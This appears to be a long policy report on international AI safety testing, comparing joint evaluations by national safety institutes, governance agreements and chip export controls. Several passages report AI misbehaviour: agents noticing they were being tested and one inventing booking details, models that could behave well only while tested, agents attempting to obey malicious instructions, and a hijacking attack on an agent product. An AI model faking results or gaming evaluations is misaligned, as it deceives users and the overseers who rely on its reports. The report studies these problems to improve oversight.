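Human reviewers disagreed with the better AI judge on 15–36% of tasks and with the other on 23–41%. They often disagreed about what counted as a failure. If an agent began a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question, humans tended to fail it for partial compliance, whereas some AI judges passed it because the crime was incomplete. Humans also disagreed with each other about borderline tasks, such as sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

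The exercise's report gives two figures for the larger model's pass rate in English, the baseline. The Canadian team reports 57.1% and the French team reports 60%. The teams may have treated unclear cases differently. The gap is only four or five tasks out of 156, but it is about as large as the differences between some languages.

The Canadians also showed how a good safety score can mislead. The smaller model's rate of leaking private information was 8 percentage points lower in Farsi than in English. But when they read what the agent had done, they found it had often tried to obey the malicious instruction but couldn't use the tools. They expect the model to become less safe in Farsi as it gets better at the language.

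Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests on two more models, E and F. They first ran the same baseline, then each changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did. Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on an easier set of puzzles called Intercode and about 10% on Cybench. Doubling the limit on how much text the models could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, hardly helped.

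Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Model E got worse as the temperature rose, while Model F hardly changed. The key findings at the end of the report swap the two models, and a government that read only that summary would not have noticed the error.

Some failures came from the tests themselves. One Intercode puzzle told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when it was really named "encrypt.py", and the mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Not every fault would have caused the failure, and a better model could have worked around many of them. Still, the raw scores probably understated both models' hacking ability.

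### Singapore and South Korea build the same test twice

The 2025 test used shared software, but in 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes agreed on 12 scenarios, three models and a marking scheme, then built their testing systems separately (Baek, Noh and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). In one scenario, an assistant had to arrange a meeting with another company and send round the notes from the previous meeting, which included a reminder to consider suing that company.

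On Singapore's six scenarios, Model B completed the task both correctly and safely in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore (58.3%) and 21 of 60 in South Korea (35.0%). Differences in correctness explain almost all of the gap, because the model handled the data safely in every Singaporean run and all but one Korean run. A ranking of the three models by how often they completed these tasks fully correctly would have put Model B first in Singapore and last in South Korea.

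Several differences between the systems might explain the gap. Each institute had another AI model play the user, but in Singapore it spoke with the agent directly, while in South Korea the agent had to call a tool to ask it a question. Singapore used more simulated services and South Korea more live ones. Baek and colleagues deliberately kept such differences to see whether the same failures would appear under different conditions. Many did, and no model completed everything correctly and safely in either country. However, this design makes it impossible to tell which difference caused the gap.

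Agents also sometimes noticed that they were being tested. When a flight-booking website wouldn't open, one agent reasoned that it was in a demonstration and invented the reservation details. Its scores would therefore be a poor guide to how it handles real bookings.

### What two institutes have to match

If the British and Japanese institutes both want to know whether a new model can break into a hospital's network, they first need the same version of the model. One product name can cover several versions, and a hosting company may run a compressed copy that makes more mistakes. Vij and colleagues say both of their models, including Mistral Large, have 20–30 billion parameters, but the open-weight versions of Mistral Large available at the time had 123 billion, so anyone repeating the test would have to ask which model they used.

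The institutes then have to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on or off. Testing with them on measures what an ordinary customer could get the model to do, while testing with them off measures what someone could get it to do after stealing a copy or finding a jailbreak. The two results might therefore be very different even if both are correct.

The tasks must match down to the file names, and so must the tools and the computer the agent uses. Matching one setting may not be enough. Models E and F ran at the same temperatures, but Model F also had two settings that limited unusual word choices, which may be why it reacted less.

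A country's score depends partly on which runs it counts. Singapore left out runs that hit its limit on steps, which happened in 17 of its 180 runs on the Korean scenarios and in none of South Korea's. For Model C, Singapore left out eight of 60 runs and counted 10 successes in the other 52, or 19.2%, slightly better than South Korea's 11 of 60, or 18.3%. If Singapore had counted those eight runs as failures, its success rate would have been 16.7%, below South Korea's.

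The hardest part to match is elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's guidance document, recommends that testers always score answers in the same way but sometimes elicit them differently. If the aim is to find a model's best performance, a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability. Two institutes could then use different prompts and still run a fair comparison if they put in similar effort and recorded every change. Similar effort is hard to define, though. In 2024, the American team put more work into its prompts than its partners did, and its score was five to nine points higher.

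The number of attempts can change a score even more. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 10% of independent attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will report 10%. An institute that allows ten and counts any success will report about 65%, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The 65% figure is more useful to a hospital if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, while the 10% figure is more useful if one failed attempt would raise the alarm.

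This calculation applies to repeated attempts at one task. If the 10% were an average over many tasks, and the model always solved a tenth of them and never solved the rest, ten attempts would still give 10%. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases. On about half of the Intercode tasks, Models E and F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so extra attempts would have raised their scores considerably.

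Chance can also make two institutes' results differ when the model's true success rate is the same in both places. In another invented example, one institute sees 3 successes in ten runs and its partner sees 6. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37, meaning that if the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time. The institutes would have no good evidence of a real difference, though they could not rule one out. The same proportions over thirty runs each, 9 successes and 18, would give a p-value of about 0.04.

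The same test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the 35 and 21 successes in Singapore and South Korea, so chance is a less likely explanation there. But that figure overstates the evidence against chance, because each country's sixty runs were ten repeats of six scenarios. A model that had trouble with one scenario in South Korea would have failed it repeatedly.

### What the members have agreed

The members have turned some of these lessons into common rules. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points they had agreed on by early 2026. The members want testers to state their aims in advance, give margins of error, report how they elicited the model's abilities, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.

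The guidance that followed in July 2026 is only for outside testers who use existing benchmarks that software can mark. It leaves out tests of safeguards, most of the special problems of testing agents, and studies of whether a model helps a person do something they otherwise couldn't, such as making a pathogen. An ally would learn the most about danger from those tests. UK AISI reports that members will focus on agents next.

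Allied governments have not settled how much to tell each other. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), Canada's safety institute recommends being open about aims and methods while withholding details that could help an attacker, including jailbreaks and test questions about biological weapons. This is sensible, but it makes tests of the most dangerous abilities the hardest for an ally to repeat.

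### The closer American-British partnership

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together and exchange staff. Late that year, their institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Each institute ran its own tests on overlapping subjects, including hacking and biology, so they could compare findings without needing identical scores.

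This kind of testing can make a product safer. In 2025 the American centre found a way to take control of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The Network's exercises have not produced a comparable result, because they were meant to improve testing methods.

The United States also keeps some of its tests secret. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 told the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of how much models can help with cyberattacks, and gave the Energy Department a similar task for nuclear and radiological weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the unclassified testing. Secrecy makes sense because a detailed benchmark on weapons design would partly serve as a manual, and a developer who saw the questions could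 train a model to pass.

But a secret benchmark is hard to share. British officials with the right clearance might be able to examine one, but Kenyan officials almost certainly could not. An ally that receives only a score has to trust that the software extracted the answers correctly and that the model was allowed enough output to finish them. In 2024 Singapore's score on school maths was wrong by more than six points, and the teams found the cause only because they could read each other's logs.

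The British institute reportedly has a budget of about £66 million a year, which at recent exchange rates is more than eight times the $10 million reported for its American counterpart. The comparison is rough, because the American centre can also draw on NIST and other agencies' laboratories. Still, the United States has most of the frontier companies but the smaller dedicated testing budget, and the British institute has much of the staff and experience the Network depends on.

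Running a benchmark is fairly cheap. The hacking baseline of July 2025 covered 119 puzzles, with ten attempts each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so testing one model could use almost 3 billion tokens. That would cost about $15,000 at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens. Skilled people are scarcer. For the fraud and privacy tests, members translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools, and native speakers then had to read more than 2,800 records of what the agents did. A small institute could afford the computing but have nobody who can recognise a flawed hacking task.

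### Access and the power to stop a release

None of the joint exercises required a company to hand over an unreleased model, so they did not have to address the most awkward question, which is what companies will let the institutes see. The models the Network named were all open-weight, so the institutes could download them. The three models in the 2026 test were available through ordinary online interfaces.

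Testing a closed model before release requires the developer's cooperation. An institute with the least access can only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer does. One with more access might also be able to switch off safeguards, see the model's hidden reasoning and learn how the developer trained it. One with full access can also examine the model's parameters. Two institutes with different access could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, even if neither made a mistake.

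Companies can also favour one government over another, as Anthropic did after the June 2026 shutdown when it promised only the US government early access. An institute that relies on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Nothing in the exercises shows that this has affected a result, but a legal right of access would remove that reason.

Even with full access, the institutes could not stop a dangerous model from going on sale. They can warn the developer, advise their own government and tell their partners. The EU's AI Office is a partial exception, since it belongs to the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act. In the United States, the commerce secretary, not the testing centre inside his department, issued the order that took Fable 5 offline.

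The Network's members also have no duty to act on each other's findings, and a good result in one country does not count as approval in another. If the British and Japanese institutes agreed that a new model could break into a hospital's computer systems, the developer could still release it unless a government with the legal power to block the release intervened.

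## How much national control would a common testing standard cost?

A common testing standard could be loose, with two safety institutes sharing their findings, or tight, with a joint body that can block the sale of a model in every member state. The loose versions would take almost no control away from a government, while the tight ones would take away its decision about which models its citizens may use. Governments signed two declarations on AI testing in autumn 2026, and neither requires them to give up that decision.

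### Five degrees of integration

Suppose a company is about to release a new model, and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes have both had a chance to test it.

The loosest arrangement is an exchange of test results. If Canada finds that the model can write working malware for a water plant's controls, it tells Australia, which is expected to return the favour. Both countries still make their own decisions about the model, but they give up the option of keeping their results to themselves. Britain and Norway are close allies, but they have not quite got this far. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 12 November 2026, their ministers "committed to explore" sharing best practice on testing and exchanging knowledge of what advanced systems can do, which is still some way short of promising to send each other results.

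With common methods, both institutes give the model the same tasks, tools and number of attempts, as the joint testing exercises have tried to do. Canadian and Australian scores are then comparable, the institutes can divide the work, and the company prepares for one set of tests instead of two. Australia gives up a little freedom to design the test around its own concerns. If it wants ten tasks about desalination plants and the common test includes only two, it can run the other eight at its own expense.

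Mutual recognition is a much bigger step, because a model approved by Canada can then go on sale in Australia without an Australian decision. The company goes through testing once, Australians get the model sooner, and a country with no laboratory can use another's. In exchange, Australia accepts the risk of Canada's mistakes and Canada's threshold for acceptable danger, which can differ from its own.

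Common pass marks fix that threshold for all members. They might agree, for example, to ban the sale of any model that breaks into a mock hospital network in more than 5% of attempts. Developers could then no longer look for the country with the easiest threshold, but each government would lose the political choice of how much risk to accept for how much benefit. A country whose hospitals run on old, unprotected computers might have wanted 1%, while one with a severe shortage of doctors might have wanted 10%. Each could still run the test itself and decide whether a model had passed. The shared threshold would also work only if every member tested in the same way, including using the same number of attempts.

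A joint body that can block a release decides for every member. It would protect each member from a dangerous model that another would have let through, which no national regulator can do. Australia would give up the final decision and could not allow the sale of a blocked model, even if its own testers had cleared it. This would contradict Amodei's assurance that members keep full authority over their own affairs. Intelligence agencies would surely ask for an exemption for government use, and would press hardest for the most capable models.

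### What aviation regulators share, and what they keep

Aircraft certification is the closest working precedent for mutual recognition between the United States and the EU, which have shared the work under a bilateral agreement since 2011. When Boeing designs an airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the main certification. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, then validates the result, concentrating on features that are new or that European rules treat differently, and issues its own certificate. For an Airbus, the agencies swap roles. They accept each other's approvals of many standard parts and minor design changes without a further check.

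Each side still makes its own final decision on an airliner. The agreement lets each set its own level of safety and act at once against a danger, so most of what they have given up is repeating each other's work. A manufacturer can't choose the more lenient agency either, because the authority responsible for the place where it designs the aircraft always does the main job.

The Boeing 737 MAX put this under strain. The FAA certified it in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing had not presented MCAS as critical to safety, and the European regulators did not examine it closely. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and EASA did so the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March, after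 most of the world had acted.

EASA then refused to rely on the FAA's approval of the repairs. It reviewed the design itself, flew its own tests and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA, on somewhat different conditions. For example, it allowed pilots to turn off a vibrating stall warning that could distract them when a sensor failed. The agreement stayed in force, but Patrick Ky, who then led EASA, told the European Parliament that his agency would examine American designs more closely from then on.

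Much of the trouble began in the US certification that the agreement relied on, because the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. A panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for anyone there to see what the software could do. EASA's follow-up review in 2017 depended on the same documents, so it repeated the mistake. A safety institute that reads only the developer's safety report and an ally's summary of it would be in the same position.

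Aviation was also easier to coordinate than AI would be. American and European design rules were already similar when the two sides began to rely on each other's certificates, and both drew on decades of accident investigations. A new airliner takes years to certify, whereas an AI company may release several models a year and change one overnight. Authorities could also ground the 737 MAX, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the emergency power that saved the aviation agreement would be much less useful for AI.

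### Five testers and two kinds of mistake

The safety a group gains from pooling its tests depends heavily on how it combines the verdicts. In an invented example, five countries each test every new model before release. Each country misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

If any of the five testers can block a release, a dangerous model gets through only when all five miss it, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. But a safe model also needs all five to clear it. That has a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the group blocks 23% of safe models. If instead one approval opens every market and a company may apply to all five testers, a dangerous model stays out only when all five catch it. That has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%, so a dangerous model gets through 67% of the time.

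| Rule for the group | Dangerous model gets through | Group blocks a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Any one tester can block | 0.03% | 23% |
| Two objections block | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Three objections block | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| The tester in the developer's home country decides for all | 20% | 5% |
| One approval opens every market | 67% | Almost never |

Requiring two objections to block a model looks much better than a single veto. It still stops more than 99% of dangerous models and blocks only a tenth as many safe ones. Letting a model's home country decide, roughly as aviation does when the validating agency checks nothing, is no better than having only one tester.

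The EU uses the worst rule for safety with medical devices, where approval from any one of several private bodies in different countries opens the whole EU market. In 2012 reporters from the BMJ and The Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant that resembled ones already withdrawn for harming patients, took it to several of these bodies and found one willing to approve it. The EU has since tightened the rules.

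Full national control does badly on the same figures. If each of the five countries decides only for its own market, a dangerous model reaches any given market 20% of the time, but the chance that it is on sale in at least one of them is again 67%. Each country faces only its own 20% risk when the harm stays local, as with a model that gives wrong advice on Australian pensions. But if a model can help someone make a pathogen, a buyer in the most careless country can endanger the other four, whose stricter decisions protect them very little. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the same point in explaining his support for an international call for testing, saying that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

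All this assumes that the testers fail independently, but common methods make that less likely. Five institutes that use the same tasks, software and AI judge may all miss the same danger, for instance because the model detects the test and behaves well until it ends. If the institutes always make the same mistakes, five testers are equivalent to one, and every row of the table becomes 20% and 5%.

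A halfway case is more realistic. Suppose one dangerous model in ten gets past the shared method and therefore all five testers, while the rest of each tester's misses are independent. If any tester can block a model, the share of dangerous models that get through rises from 0.03% to 10%, about 300 times as many. If one approval opens every market, the share falls from 67% to 50%, because a company gains less from applying to another tester.

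Common testing methods therefore suit a group whose members recognise each other's approvals, but they weaken a group that relies on members' power to veto releases. They may still be worth having in both, since working together can improve every member's testing and results can't be compared without them. But a group with vetoes should agree on a core of shared tests and let each member add its own, preferably without disclosing the exact tests to the others.

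### The Call for Control

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. It lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. She also noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing.

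The signatories are Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The group extends beyond democracies to countries such as Kazakhstan, which had already joined both Pax Silica and China's AI organisation. Only five of the International Network's ten founding members signed. Britain and the United States, whose institutes have done much of the testing of unreleased models, did not.

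The leaders "call for" companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access. Only a legislature can make such testing compulsory for a company rather than just for its staff, and none of the signatories promised to pass a law. The leaders also ask governments and regional bodies to "further develop and coordinate common standards" and share reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution".

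Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared that institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison is apt, and it shows the proposal's limits. The nuclear agency can inspect a reactor and report a violation to the Security Council, but it can't shut the reactor down. The AI institution would set standards, enable verification and "convene states" when models reached certain levels of capability, but each member would then decide what to do. As Hindustan Times (2026) points out, the Call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and makes no test compulsory.

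Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws instead, including those against computer hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He is right that nothing in the Call prevents a government from acting now. But hacking laws apply after a break-in, while a pre-release test is meant to find out beforehand whether a model could carry one out.

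### The Paris Declaration

President Macron hosted a meeting on AI security, partly by video, on 9 November 2026. It ended with a declaration that both governments and companies signed, but the published lists of signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil-society organisations.

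Japan did not sign, as its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, confirmed the next day. The nine states on the Dutch list are also exactly those whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so the list may be a copy of the attendance list. Six is the safer count of signatories, but the declaration stayed open to new signatures and the Dutch published their list a day after the Canadians, so Britain or Sierra Leone could have joined in between.

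The United States and China are missing from either count. The American treasury secretary attended but did not sign. Google, Meta and xAI are not among the companies.

The declaration is more detailed than the Call, and its wording gets weaker as the subject gets more awkward.

| Subject | What the signatories promise | How they limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | They are "committed to establishing a common framework" | No date, and no body to run it |
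| Test results | They "agree to publish" findings in a standard format and build a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Outside testers | Developers will "support the evaluation of models" | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms", including during training | Only for operations "within their control" |
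| Incident reports | They "recognize the value" of stronger reporting | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Large-scale harm | Policy makers "recognize the need" for clear legal responsibility | No promise of a law |

The shutdown promise is the most useful of these because it covers models that a company is still training or uses only internally, and several of 2026's worst incidents involved such models. The promise can't help with an open-weight model running on somebody else's machines, and the developers only "acknowledge" the danger that users will remove the safeguards.

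The most important clause for national control, under the heading of responsibility, commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". So each country decides which standards apply, if any. Norway's authorities may write a standard, recognise the British one or do neither. If they do neither, a developer can comply strictly in Norway without changing anything. The word "recognized" leaves room for mutual recognition later, but nothing obliges a government to accept another's standard or test result.

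The clause also doesn't specify which country's authority is responsible for a company that trains a model in Texas, has an office in Paris and sells to customers in Bahrain. If the home country's authority is responsible, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft answer to a government that didn't sign. If the authority in each market is responsible, they could face a different standard in every signatory country, which is the problem a common framework is supposed to solve.

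The official texts differ on verification, which bears on national control. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy both list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy omits the word. The difference most likely comes from an earlier draft. According to Libnanews (2026), the French communiqué mentions neither a timetable nor sanctions.

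Of the five degrees, the declaration promises some exchange of results and the beginnings of common methods. It sets no pass mark and creates no body that could block a release.

### A law, an accord and a refusal to sign

Countries would have to add a common standard to very different national systems. The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test a model itself, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

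Yet the Act does not make a developer of such a model wait for approval, so no European certificate exists for another country to recognise. It also sets no numerical pass mark. Under the accompanying code of practice, each company sets its own threshold for unacceptable risk and explains it to the Commission's AI Office. The Act allows foreign bodies to certify some narrower systems, such as certain biometric ones, if their country has a recognition agreement with the EU. That provision does not cover frontier testing, though it would be a sensible template for it.

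The United States, by contrast, withdrew two models from every customer in June 2026 without publishing a standard that they had failed. Fortune (2026) wrote that summer that frontier systems were being restricted and selectively released "with few rules or transparency". On 29 September six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord with President Trump. AP reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An allied government could read an auditor's findings if a company chose to share them, but it could hardly treat them as American approval, because no American authority would have given it.

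OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both the accord and the Paris Declaration, and must also obey the AI Act when they sell in Europe. They could satisfy all three with one thorough test, but they could also meet the two voluntary agreements with a much weaker test than the Act requires.

Japan's AI law has no penalties, and the country opposes settling on a single model of oversight for now. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the Paris meeting that countries share the goal of safe frontier AI but may take different approaches to it, including on oversight, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026). She wants governments to make better use of the Hiroshima AI Process, the voluntary framework that Japan led within the G7 in 2023. Kihara said it was too early to prejudge any particular approach.

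Japan also had a domestic reason not to sign a text about whose rules count, since it was still rewriting its own. On 22 October Kihara had asked ministers to review the AI law and strengthen Japan's safety institute, and had left "strengthening AI governance" until after the new year. Takaichi also hopes to host an AI summit soon (Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*), where Japan would have more say over the wording.

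The best argument for Japan's position is that nobody yet knows how to test a frontier model well. If every ally adopted one method now, they would all miss the same problems and have no other method to compare it with. This is a good argument against a single method but a weaker one against a common threshold for biological weapons, because Japan's strict approach cannot protect it if a neighbour's lenient one allows a dangerous model to be released.

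### Reasons to keep control

Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. The United States will not give its classified weapons tests to a joint body, so the other members would have to trust its results when deciding whether to block a model. Each government could keep its own test secret and share only the verdict, while a few cleared officials from other countries watch the test run. Secrecy even has an advantage, because a flaw in one of five secret tests is less likely to affect every verdict than a flaw in a single public test. But members benefit only if they agree beforehand to act on verdicts they can't fully check.

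A country with a leading AI company wants quick approvals for it and may be tempted to find fault with its competitors. In the invented example, suppose one of the five testers starts wrongly failing 30% of safe foreign models instead of 5%. If any tester can block a model, the group now blocks 43% of those models, up from 23%. If two must object, the figure rises only from 2.3% to 6.5%. Members could also require written reasons and a second test by a country with no company in the market. These rules would discourage unfair objections but also slow down valid ones. A government worried that foreign officials could delay its best company therefore has a reason to bargain over the voting rule, but not necessarily to refuse the whole arrangement.

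Favouritism can also take the form of leniency, which is a danger under mutual recognition. A member that hoped to attract developers could approve almost anything, and every other member would have to let it in. Some middle powers might jointly impose conditions on market access, but these would have the same weakness if a company needed approval from only one of them.

Many governments have no one who can test a frontier model. They already rely on what the developer or a larger ally tells them, so their control over whether to approve a model is only partly real. They would give up little by recognising approval by a competent foreign regulator, much as most countries fly Boeings and Airbuses without ever having certified an airliner. But they should keep the power to block a model in an emergency. Dozens of governments that could not have certified the 737 MAX grounded it before the FAA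 did.

A state with weak testers adds much more risk if its approval binds others than if it can only block models. Suppose one of the five misses 80% of dangerous models instead of 20%. If one approval opens every market, a dangerous model gets through 92% of the time instead of 67%. If any tester can block a model, a dangerous one still gets through only 0.13% of the time. An alliance can therefore let a weak member block models, but should be cautious about letting it approve them for everyone. It can also help that member improve its testing. The Call includes a request for countries in all regions to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered his institute's expertise at the Paris meeting.

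These points favour a modest design. Members would keep the right to refuse any model in their own market. A serious objection from one institute would delay a release everywhere for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while other institutes repeated the test with their own methods. A second objection would keep the model off sale. Each government would give up little beyond the right to release a model that two allies had found dangerous.

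Most of them could not yet join such an arrangement, however. The European Commission can order a model off the European market, and the US government has improvised a similar power from its export laws. Britain and Japan have no law written for the purpose, so their governments would have to acquire the power to stop a release before they could agree to share it.

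## Does shutting China out slow it down, or speed up the race?

Shutting China out makes AI development safer only if it extends the democracies' lead more than it strengthens China's determination to catch up. Export controls have clearly left Chinese companies with fewer chips, but it is much less clear how far they have held back Chinese models. In July 2026, China founded an AI organisation that has attracted more states than the American supply-chain coalition.

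### Why people expect opposite results

The case for exclusion rests on chipmaking machines that China can't yet make and that allies can refuse to sell. The German Marshall Fund concludes that controls on frontier AI won't work without the allies that hold crucial parts of the chip supply chain. With fewer chips, a Chinese company can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers. The democracies could then use part of their lead to work on safety. If a developer twelve months ahead caught its new model deceiving testers, it could work on the problem for three months and still be nine months ahead, while a developer only six weeks ahead would have to release the model or risk losing its position.

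Opponents of shutting China out expect it to react. Amodei's 2024 essay says that democracies should use AI for military superiority until their adversaries accept a bargain. Chinese leaders who read it could reasonably conclude that they must not lose, and respond by spending more, testing less and buying Chinese chips even when they are worse. Guaranteed orders would help Huawei improve. If its chips eventually matched Nvidia's, the allies would lose their best means of pressure. Chip controls could therefore slow China for several years but leave it harder to influence afterwards.

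### What the three countries control

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of chips above limits on computing speed and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections to other chips, and sold it in China until Washington tightened the limits in October 2023. In December 2024 the United States also restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need, including memory that South Korean companies make with American technology.

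Since July 2023, Japan has required licences to export 23 kinds of chip-making equipment, including machines for cleaning wafers, depositing thin layers and etching patterns. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. In September 2023 the government began to require licences for the best machines in ASML's older generation, and it added two more models a year later, though neither its rules nor Japan's name China.

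Chinese chipmakers used the months between the American and allied rules to stock up, and they could still buy ASML's less advanced machines. China provided 36% of ASML's sales in 2024. The German Marshall Fund thinks the existing multilateral export control bodies are too slow to fix such gaps, because they have many members and decide by consensus. It wants a smaller coalition of the states that hold the essential parts of the supply chain.

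### Chips bought, smuggled and made at home

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first American export rules. Smugglers have supplied many more chips than that. The H200 has about the same raw computing power as the H100, so the million H200s that Washington could approve under its January 2026 rule would fall well inside Epoch AI's range for the chips smuggled through 2025. American licensing officials could therefore let China buy about as much computing power as it got from years of smuggling.

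China's AI chip output is growing from a small base. McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, forecast that Huawei's AI chips would supply 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. That percentage can fall while Huawei's output rises, because Nvidia is growing faster. The forecast would be wrong if China solved its manufacturing problems early. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

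China would have built some of these substitutes even without controls. The state began funding its chip industry on a large scale in 2014, eight years before the first American rules. The controls probably added urgency, and in May 2024 Beijing set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). But in September 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip that Washington still allowed. Beijing evidently wants independence for its own sake, so if allies relaxed their controls to slow Huawei down, it might not work.

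Retaliation is easier to trace to the controls. China announced on 3 July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its rules, that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. China banned sales of both metals to the United States on 3 December 2024, a day after Washington announced a new package of controls.

### A lag with several possible causes

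Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Britain's AI Security Institute, citing outside data, put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones in December 2025. The British figure is only a rough guide to China, because some open-weight models are American or European and some Chinese models are closed. Both estimates predate the frontier models of summer 2026. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, but it doubts they will match Mythos 5 soon.

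The delay caused by the controls is the difference between China's actual lag and the lag it would have had with free access to chips. Nobody can observe the second lag. With an actual lag of seven months, the controls gained the democracies five months if China would otherwise have been two months behind, but nothing if it would have been seven months behind anyway because American companies started earlier and had more money.

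Other factors can hide the effect of the controls. Chinese developers learn from published research and can train their models on the outputs of American ones, which narrows the gap however few chips they have. Chips bought before a ban keep working for years, so the shortage is delayed. A lag that stays the same in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. If frontier progress doubles in speed, a model that is still seven months behind is about twice as far behind in ability.

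Evidence from inside the industry is more direct, though there is little of it. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a July 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Epoch AI found in January 2025 that the compute behind the leading Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, while the leading models worldwide had grown about fivefold. The slower growth is consistent with a chip shortage, but it began almost a year before the first export controls. On balance, the controls have probably done more to limit how many experiments Chinese companies run and how many customers they serve than to delay the best Chinese models. The delay could grow as training runs get larger.

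Controls on models can backfire sooner than controls on chips. According to the German Marshall Fund, several reports suggest that the American restrictions of June 2026 helped AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia. A bank in Jakarta that loses access to Fable 5 can switch to a Chinese model the same day, and that model's developer gains a customer.

### Racing to the Precipice

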